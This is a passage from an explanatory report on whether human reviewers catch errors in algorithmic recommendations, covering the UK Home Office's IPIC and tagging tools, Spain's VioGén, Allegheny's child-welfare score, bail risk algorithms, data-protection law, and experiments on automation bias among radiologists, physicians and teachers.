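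The evidence also lacks IPIC's error rate, the share of errors that caseworkers catch, and the share of sound recommendations they reject. Caseworkers do reject some recommendations. Privacy International cites examples from the files of one law firm's clients, but says these were clear-cut cases, such as a person who had no travel document. These rejections show that caseworkers catch some errors that are plain from the record, but not what happens when the facts are harder to judge.

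The Home Office may already hold much of the missing evidence. It checks a random sample of data from its rules every year. According to a 2021 inspection report, staff in the unit that shares details with other agencies also sampled 100 cases a month, or 1,200 a year, to check that the rules had worked correctly. If 5% were wrong, a sample of that size would estimate the error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. To provide the missing evidence, the sample would have to include accepted recommendations, and a second official would have to judge each case afresh. Under the unit's manual, a manager instead looks over decisions that caseworkers have already made and clicks to approve them.

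Chiusi (2026) still calls IPIC "opaque" in *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group. The Home Office argues that people could use details of how IPIC ranks cases to avoid enforcement. That is a reason to hide the ranking rules, but it is hard to see how knowing whether caseworkers accept 80% or 99% of recommendations would help anyone evade removal.

### A tool that could not recommend ending a tag

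The complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which helped officials decide every three months whether to keep tracking people on immigration bail by GPS. A caseworker filled in a form, and the tool returned either red, meaning the person should keep the ankle tag, or green, meaning they should move to a handheld tracker with a fingerprint scanner. The tool could not recommend ending the tracking, and according to Privacy International, the forms gave caseworkers no way to record that decision either.

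Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when the Home Office says it used the tool in every case, officials carried out 1,768 reviews and ended tracking in 0.9% of them, or about 16. Privacy International presents this as evidence of poor oversight, but the law partly explains the low figure, because it obliges the Home Office to track people facing deportation unless that would breach their human rights or be impractical. The figure also doesn't measure how often caseworkers departed from a red or green result, which nobody has published. The design is better evidence of poor oversight, because if the right decision was to end tracking, the tool's result was bound to be wrong and a caseworker who followed the form could not correct it.

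Supervisor reviews also made it easier to keep an ankle tag than to replace it. According to the training materials, a supervisor could send a case back if the caseworker wanted to replace the tag with the handheld device, but only sent feedback if the caseworker kept the tag.

The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because it had too little evidence that the tool saved work. In May 2024 it told a tagged man's solicitors by letter that a tool of this kind had played a part in reviewing his case, but the date of that review is redacted.

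### VioGén: what 95% agreement leaves open

Spain has published more about VioGén, which its police use to estimate the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer answers questions about the case, and the software calculates a risk level that guides how much protection the woman gets. The officer can raise the level but not lower it. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish non-profit, reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the software's result in 95% of cases. Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré gave the same figure in The New York Times in July 2024, citing officials. The figure is for the version that Spain replaced in January 2025.

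This agreement rate does not by itself prove that officers rubber-stamp the result, although critics often quote it as proof. If officers raise 500 scores in 10,000, those could include all the scores that were too low, some of them, or none.

VioGén's design makes the figure even harder to interpret. Officers cannot lower a score, so their catch rate for scores that are too high is zero, however carefully they check. Officers also supply the answers the software uses to calculate the score. An officer who thinks a woman is in serious danger may answer the doubtful questions in ways that raise the score, and if the software then returns a high score, the case counts as agreement.

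Later attacks are only a partial guide to the errors, and they don't show whether officers were checking the ratings. Satariano and Toll Pifarré reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The software had rated 55 of the women (56%) at negligible or low risk. They also reported that 83% of women with active cases had one of these ratings. If that share was similar over the years of the killings, women with higher ratings were nearly four times as likely to be killed as the rest, so the ratings do have predictive value. The comparison probably understates that value, because women with higher ratings also received more protection.

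### Could a reviewer who catches almost nothing satisfy the law?

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision reviewed by a human falls outside this rule only if the oversight is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An official could do all of this and still miss nearly every error. The guidelines also require the reviewer to have actual influence on the result, but a reviewer who overrules only sound decisions would meet that requirement too.

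The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score, and a bank decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it, and noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If a reviewer approves every recommendation, the recommendation would probably count as an automated decision under this test. But how often reviewers follow a score doesn't show how many errors they catch, so a judge would need other evidence to tell a good reviewer from a bad one. Privacy International wants the ICO to apply the court's reasoning to the harm score that sets the minimum time a person spends on an ankle tag, since caseworkers cannot change it.

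Earlier in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined how Uber reviewed decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that members of its risk team had investigated each case. According to Privacy International's summary of the ruling, the court found that the process did not examine all the relevant information and gave drivers no chance to respond. It also found that Uber had not shown that its reviewers had the necessary knowledge or training, and that their involvement was no more than a "symbolic act". A well-trained reviewer who hears every driver out and then always sides with the software could still meet these standards. But hearing the driver adds information that the software lacks, and IPIC's caseworkers may never get such information.

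The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since rewritten the UK's version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful" or mention errors, so the involvement of the reviewer with a near-zero catch rate could count as meaningful here too. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC does not profile people, but according to Privacy International, the department stated in its own data protection assessment that it does.

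Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. Someone can be aware of automation bias and still be subject to it, so a system could comply fully even if its reviewer catches no errors. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, the Act also requires two people to verify each match separately. It exempts police and immigration authorities from this rule where national or EU law considers it disproportionate.

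These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including many in policing and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The listed uses include assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which is what VioGén does. The Act does not bind the Home Office, and a tool like IPIC might fall outside it even in an EU country, because the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

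None of the five standards requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors, or even requires anyone to measure the share they catch. A law could require organisations to plant errors in the cases reviewers check and report how many the reviewers catch.

### Does a weak reviewer make a bad tool acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that staff be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green writes that the evidence suggests people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect. As a result, he argues, the policies make governments feel safe adopting flawed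 or controversial algorithms, and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto the staff who use them.

The freedom of information case over IPIC fits his second objection fairly well. The regulator accepted that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool and noted that staff can reject its recommendations. Having a reviewer was enough for that legal purpose. The regulator's notice and the Home Office statements quoted in it contain no information on how often staff reject recommendations.

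Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Critics can object that this would hold algorithms to a higher standard than governments apply to officials working alone, whose error rates are rarely known either.

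Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to have a person decide. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe others, such as justifying a decision, respecting the dignity of the person affected and taking responsibility for the outcome. Someone facing detention may reasonably want a named official who must give reasons and whom a lawyer can challenge, even if that official is no more accurate than the software.

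This is a good argument for human decisions, but it gives little support to a process like IPIC's. Officials don't record a reason when they accept a recommendation, and the person affected doesn't know there was a recommendation to challenge. It can also be unfair to hold officials responsible for decisions they don't really control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they could barely influence.

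The strength of Green's objection depends on what would happen without the reviewer. If the Home Office would use the tool anyway, even a weak reviewer may remove a few errors, provided she doesn't introduce more. If the tool is lawful or politically acceptable only because someone reviews its output, a weak reviewer allows it to be used and lets through every error she misses. The second situation seems closer to the truth for decisions as serious as detention, because Article 22 and its UK successor both apply fewer restrictions when a human is involved.

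The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, shares some of Green's doubts. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) finds that many common assumptions about how people monitor these systems are too optimistic. It still considers oversight worthwhile and recommends practical measures for developers and the organisations that use the systems. The Home Office's defence of IPIC depends on a similar assumption, that caseworkers who are free to reject a wrong recommendation will recognise it as wrong.

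## Risk scores in child welfare and the courts: overrides that help and overrides that harm

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided some of the evidence that is missing for IPIC. In the first 17 months after the county's child-abuse hotline adopted a risk score, the fault sometimes caused staff to see a wrong score. Researchers later worked out the correct scores and found that staff had resisted many of the wrong ones. Bail judges can also overrule a risk score, but in a large city where economists compared their overrides with the algorithm, most judges' overrides made the decisions worse.

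### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, the law requires the county to investigate some allegations, such as sexual abuse. A call worker decides whether the county should investigate the rest. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps with these decisions by giving the worker a score from 1 to 20. Its first version used county records about everyone named in the report, including their criminal history and past contact with child welfare services. One statistical model estimated the chance that a child would later be placed outside the home, and another estimated the chance of a further report. The worker saw the higher of the two scores, or the highest for any child if the report concerned several.

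If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". The worker could still decide against an investigation with a supervisor's approval.

Because of the fault, some database queries returned zeros, so the models could treat a family with a long history as having none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including some made before the tool was in use. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly so. Some differences arose only because the records had changed since the call, for example when staff identified a different person as the suspected abuser.

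The Allegheny workers did not rely only on the screen, since they treated reports with the same displayed score differently depending on the correct score. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the reports with a higher correct score for investigation, but only about 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. Among reports that should have had the mandatory label, workers sent about the same share for investigation whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

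Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They sent for investigation 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels and somewhat less than 34% of the right ones. If the county should have investigated every correctly labelled report, workers caught 43% of the errors, but their overrides probably did net harm. For every 1,000 labelled reports, workers overrode 340, so catches would outnumber mistaken overrides only if more than about 395 labels were wrong, which seems unlikely when most scores were accurate.

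But the score estimates only certain risks, and a worker may have good reason not to investigate a high-scoring family, for example if it was investigated recently. Some overrides of correct labels were presumably sound. Workers' responses to the fault therefore show how well they resisted incorrect scores, but not whether they improve on correct ones.

Workers overrode a third of the labels despite the approval rule. The rule may have discouraged some overrides, because workers investigated 71% of the reports that qualified for the label after the tool arrived, up from 58% of comparable reports before. The researchers could not separate the effect of the rule from that of the score. Unlike the reason box in IPIC, the rule lets a supervisor stop a bad override, though a supervisor impressed by the same high score may also stop a good one.

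### What the call workers knew

Call workers had information that the faulty score lacked, both from the call itself and from the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They could therefore depart from a wrong score without noticing the fault behind it. A worker who forms a view from the call and the records, and then gives the score some weight, will depart from a wrong score more often than from a right one.

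In Allegheny, the records were right and only their transfer to the tool failed. If the records had been wrong, as can happen with IPIC, the workers could have relied only on the call.

The score came without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing workers the inputs might have exposed the zeros, or might have persuaded them that they didn't need to open the original records.

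The workers' resistance may also fade as staff change. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior colleagues who had made these decisions before the tool was introduced. The study did not establish which group made better decisions, but workers who have always had a score have had less practice assessing a file without one.

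### Racial disparities and the tool today

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that if the county had followed the score alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been larger than it was under the workers' decisions. GroupLens (2022), a research group's blog, gives an example of how workers narrowed the gap. One worker checked criminal records only for signs of drug abuse, because a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today."

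It is unclear whether such overrides also made decisions more accurate. In the first analysis, the score alone was 4.5% more accurate than the workers using it. *Extended Analysis* (2022) repeated the comparison on corrected data, found that the score alone was 2% less accurate, and could not determine which was better.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) instead compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced, and found that it reduced the gap between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home. Vaithianathan led the team that built the tool. Together, the two findings suggest that workers with the score treated Black and white children more equally than either the workers or the score would have done alone. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child-protection score, also found that access to the score reduced racial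 disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

Allegheny County still uses the tool. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County DHS, 2019) reports that a second version replaced the faulty one in December 2018. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". A paper by Allegheny County DHS (2024) specifies that the tool estimates the chance that a judge will order the child removed from home within that time. Removal is a decision by the authorities, so the score can miss harm that never leads to removal.

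### Bail: no outcome for people who stay in jail

Bail judges in the United States decide whether someone who has been arrested should wait for trial at home or in jail. Many receive a risk score that predicts whether the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. Researchers need to know how defendants behave after release to tell whether judges' overrides correct the algorithm's mistakes. If a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, researchers can't observe whether that person would have missed court or been arrested again. They call this the selective labels problem.

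Looking only at released defendants can make an algorithm seem more accurate than it is. Suppose judges notice that some low-scoring defendants are dangerous and detain them. Because the judges have caught these errors, the low scorers they release will behave better than low scorers as a whole would have if all had been released.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this in a study of 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detention at 6, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall, so they were not rubber-stamping. The Spanish police departed from VioGén's recommendations far less often.

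Angelova and colleagues first separated skill from leniency. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If the judge overrode the algorithm only to release more or fewer people, both would have the same misconduct rate among those released. If she ranked defendants better than the algorithm did, her rate would be lower.

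The researchers then had to estimate how everyone below a given cutoff score would have behaved if released, including those who were jailed. Judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants were assigned to them almost at random, and the judges saw similar groups of people. Some judges released nearly everyone below the cutoff, so almost all the outcomes for that group were known. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone below the cutoff. They repeated this for different cutoffs to estimate what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge.

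Without the random assignment, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate. On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as about 40%.

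About 15.9% of the defendants whom judges released missed a court date or were arrested again. If judges had released everyone, that rate would have fallen to an estimated 14.7%. But because judges released only 83% of defendants, releasing the rest would have raised the number who missed court or were arrested again from about 132 to 147 per 1,000 defendants.

The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so any other aims they have should not affect their decisions. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes. Where the police look may affect arrests, but it would not explain the similar result for missed court dates.

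### What sets the better judges apart

The other 10%, about six judges, beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and had similar experience, political affiliations and legal training, but were less likely to be former police officers. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second (a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise), so the difference between judges was not just luck.

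Better and worse judges used the algorithm's own inputs in much the same way, such as prior arrests and whether the defendant was on parole. The researchers therefore looked at information that judges had and the algorithm did not, which they call private information. Here the two groups differed in several ways:

- Worse judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an address in another state, although neither fact predicted much. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors on file, which did predict misconduct.
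- Worse judges required money bail more often, by about 10 percentage points. Better judges more often set conditions that addressed a defendant's problems, such as treatment for drug or alcohol abuse.
- After a case in which a different defendant, already on pretrial release, had been arrested for a serious violent crime, worse judges cut their release rate by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. Better judges barely changed theirs.
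- In a survey, worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and better judges to mental health, drug use and money.

The researchers call this evidence suggestive because they could not vary what judges knew. But the judges had little information that the algorithm lacked. They generally decided before the hearing, from a report that listed the algorithm's inputs and a few other details. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and judges typically asked no questions.

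Pressure can make judges follow recommendations more closely without making them more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Her results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for their decisions, perhaps because a judge who followed one has some protection from blame if the defendant offends.

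### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment by randomly choosing which bail hearings would include it. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the official deciding bail saw the assessment in half of the eligible cases. The tool uses the defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit.

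*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first-arrest cases. The researchers could calculate the algorithm's recommendation in every case, including those where the judge never saw it.

| | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Agreement rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Overrides of advice to require cash bail | 57% | 48% |
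| Overrides of advice to require no cash | 15% | 11% |

Judges agreed with the tool in 75.5% of cases when they saw its recommendation and in 69.9% when they did not, so seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Without the second figure, the first could suggest that judges relied heavily on the tool. The trial worked like judgement-first review, but with different cases for the two conditions, and it provided the baseline that is missing from the published figures on VioGén.

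Randomisation also helps with selective labels. A judge can mistakenly release someone without a deposit who then misbehaves, or require cash from someone who would have behaved anyway. The second mistake can't be observed directly, but random assignment means both halves of the trial have about the same share of people who would have behaved. If showing judges the score leads them to release 10 fewer of these people without a deposit per 1,000 cases, it must also lead them to require cash from 10 more.

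Suppose that, for every 1,000 cases, judges without the score release 700 people on a signature bond, of whom 140 misbehave and 560 do not. With the score, they release 680, of whom 130 misbehave and 550 do not. The score has prevented 10 mistaken releases and caused 10 unnecessary demands for cash, so the total number of mistakes is unchanged. This calculation gives the difference in mistakes even if the total number with or without the score is unknown.

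In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the share of wrong decisions when judges saw the tool, and no evidence that judges became better at overriding it. Automatically following either the tool or Llama 3, an early open language model given the same facts about each defendant, would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed. In an earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues also found little overall effect, with some signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men.

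The final results, reported by Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, were similar. The score moved decisions modestly in the direction it recommended. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the official saw the score and 58% when the official did not. But making the score available did not significantly change the share of defendants later accused of a new crime (28% with the score and 27% without), missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

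Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool may have been poor at telling high-risk defendants from low-risk ones, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores. The choice of bail may also have little effect, because they estimate that it changes the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even a perfect reviewer with a perfect score could have prevented little misconduct. Before these findings were available, the county announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) that it would provide the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020.

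The algorithm did better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city and worse than them in Dane County, partly because the two studies used different tests. Angelova and colleagues had the algorithm release as many people as each judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's actual recommendations, which were for cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with about 25% for the judges' decisions. A tool can rank people well and still give bad advice if its threshold is too strict. The Dane County tool also seems to have ranked people poorly. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

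### When private information helps

Allegheny's call workers and the city's bail judges could both overrule the score, but they had different evidence. Call workers had correct records and an account of what was currently happening in the family. Most judges decided from a short report before the hearing, and the details the algorithm left out were often poor guides to risk.

Extra information helps a reviewer only if it is relevant to the outcome and the reviewer gives it similar weight from case to case. All the judges received the same kind of report, but only about a tenth used it well. A judge who becomes stricter after an unrelated violent crime adds noise to her decisions, even if each one seems reasonable to her.

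The contrast between the call workers and the judges may be smaller than it looks. Allegheny learns little about families it decides not to investigate, so selective labels are a problem there too. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not compare the workers with a correct score at the same investigation rate, which is the test most judges failed. Some call workers may also override correct scores for bad reasons.

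An organisation could try to give discretion only to its best reviewers, but they are hard to identify. Even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the estimates for the city's judges were generally too noisy to rate individuals reliably. It may be easier to change what all reviewers consider. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider a defendant's finances when they set money bail. A court could also remove details such as a missing telephone number from the report, if it finds from its own records that they predict little.

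## Doctors and teachers shown a wrong AI answer: experiments on anchoring

Experimenters can directly measure how often professionals correct an AI's errors by planting mistakes in answers they present as the AI's. The economists who studied bail judges could only estimate how many overrides were mistakes. In such experiments on doctors and teachers, participants left many wrong answers uncorrected, even when they had long experience or had been trained in AI. But professionals also reject AI advice that is better than their own judgement, so a remedy that only makes them more sceptical may not reduce errors.

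### Mammograms with a wrong category on the screen

Radiologists assign each mammogram a category on a standard scale called BI-RADS, which helps doctors decide what to do next. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with a suggested category on the screen. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

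| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Errors left per 100 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36 |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29 |

The third column is the catch rate. The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming that 30 of every 100 suggestions are wrong, as they were in the set of 40. Someone who approved every suggestion unread would leave 30 errors. The two less experienced groups left more than that, and the very experienced radiologists left only slightly fewer. Radiologists can reasonably disagree about neighbouring categories, which may explain many of the cases where they departed from a correct suggestion.

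The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They accepted correct suggestions about as often as the others did, so they were not simply more stubborn. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high.

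*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The experiment also compares readings with right and wrong suggestions, rather than readings with and without a suggestion. Some of the 12 mammograms might have been hard to rate anyway.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of a commercial AI product, published in July 2026 by a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers assessed mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI's marks on the images. The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The median reader found 71% of these cancers when reading alone and 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these images slightly less intently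 with the AI, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

Wrong marks on healthy tissue did not cause the same harm. In 14 such cases, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. The tool gives each mark a suspicion score, and low scores may have reassured readers. On one normal mammogram, where the three marks scored 35% or less, the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two. Readers did worse on cancers the AI left unmarked, much as Skitka's students missed events their flight aid did not announce. This was a small pilot study, and the round with AI always came second, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

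### A chatbot's planted errors and 20 hours of training

A common proposal is to train reviewers in what AI gets wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course of this kind, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

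Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Reviewers then marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each, and for sensible next steps, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025).

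Physicians given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given error-free advice named the correct main diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

These averages understate the harm in the affected cases, because half the recommendations in the second group were sound. If the planted errors did not affect the other three cases, the second group got the main diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with an error, 29 points below the first group. That is still much better than the radiologists did when shown wrong BI-RADS categories. The physicians had written cases to reason about, and some of them never looked at the chatbot's answer.

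The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by wrong advice after a 20-hour course. It can't show how much the course helped, because every participant had taken it. No group worked without the chatbot either, so part of the gap may be due to missing good advice rather than following bad advice. A physician who spotted a planted error and ignored it would still have had less help than one who received a correct recommendation.

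General training teaches doctors that a chatbot is sometimes wrong, but not which answers to doubt. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested cues meant to help with this. It gave 72 physicians trained in AI answers from ChatGPT-5.1 for six cases, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

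The cues may work less well on errors that a chatbot makes on its own. The researchers inserted the mistakes into one chatbot's recommendations, so other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. A case that leads one model to a wrong answer may also mislead the models behind the traffic light, and a green light would then make the wrong answer more convincing.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

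People may be drawn towards a wrong AI answer because it comes from a machine, or because they are drawn towards any answer they see first. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separates these two explanations in an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and entered the mark they thought it deserved. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had.

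The mark teachers were shown was always 5, which was always wrong. The exercise had five answers, and a list told the teacher which were correct. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was. The researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one in either direction. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3 points, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

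| Average fairness gap, in points | Labelled as a colleague's mark | Labelled as an AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| 5 given, 8 deserved (harsh) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 given, 2 deserved (lenient) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The AI label made teachers less likely to correct a harsh mark. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was 0.30 points (22%) wider under the AI label than under a colleague's label. Without adjustment, it was 0.20 points (14%) wider. The label made no statistically significant difference for lenient marks.

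The label matters less than these percentages make it seem. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, the average gap was nearly half of the original 3-point error, although the list in front of them showed four correct answers out of five. The AI label widened the gap by another tenth of the original error. Under both labels, teachers left larger gaps after lenient marks than after harsh ones, and they corrected a colleague's lenient marks as poorly as an AI's. No group marked the exercise without a suggested mark, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from anchoring. Some teachers may have thought that a student with one correct answer deserved more than 2.

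The teachers one might expect to supervise the AI best deferred most to its harsh mark. The label widened the gap by 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a postgraduate degree, 0.49 among those who rated their technological literacy highly and 0.53 among humanities teachers. For older teachers, those without a postgraduate degree, those less confident with technology and science teachers, the effect was small and could have been zero. The confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between groups are less certain than the overall result.

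The researchers think that when a grader is strict, "people read that as competence," as Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. In their analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability accounted for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks. But teachers on average rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, which fits this explanation poorly. They also gave the ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have rated the grader highly to justify leaving its mark unchanged.

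### Do written reasons help a reviewer find errors?

The teachers saw only a number. A reviewer who can read the AI's reasons might notice errors in them, and many proposals for human oversight rely on this. In an experiment led from Harvard Business School, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*). Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

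Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation than those working alone, especially when the recommendation was to reject an idea. Adding written rationales increased agreement further but did not improve decisions. Evaluators with AI still made better decisions than people alone, with or without rationales. The experiment included no planted errors, so some of the extra agreement was presumably with good advice. But the rationales probably increased agreement with bad advice about as much as with good advice, since decisions should otherwise have improved. Rationales also seemed to lead evaluators to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential.

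*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the project, found that rationales influenced subjective judgements at every level of expertise. Evaluators can check whether an application meets a factual requirement, but they have less evidence for checking a claim that an idea is promising.

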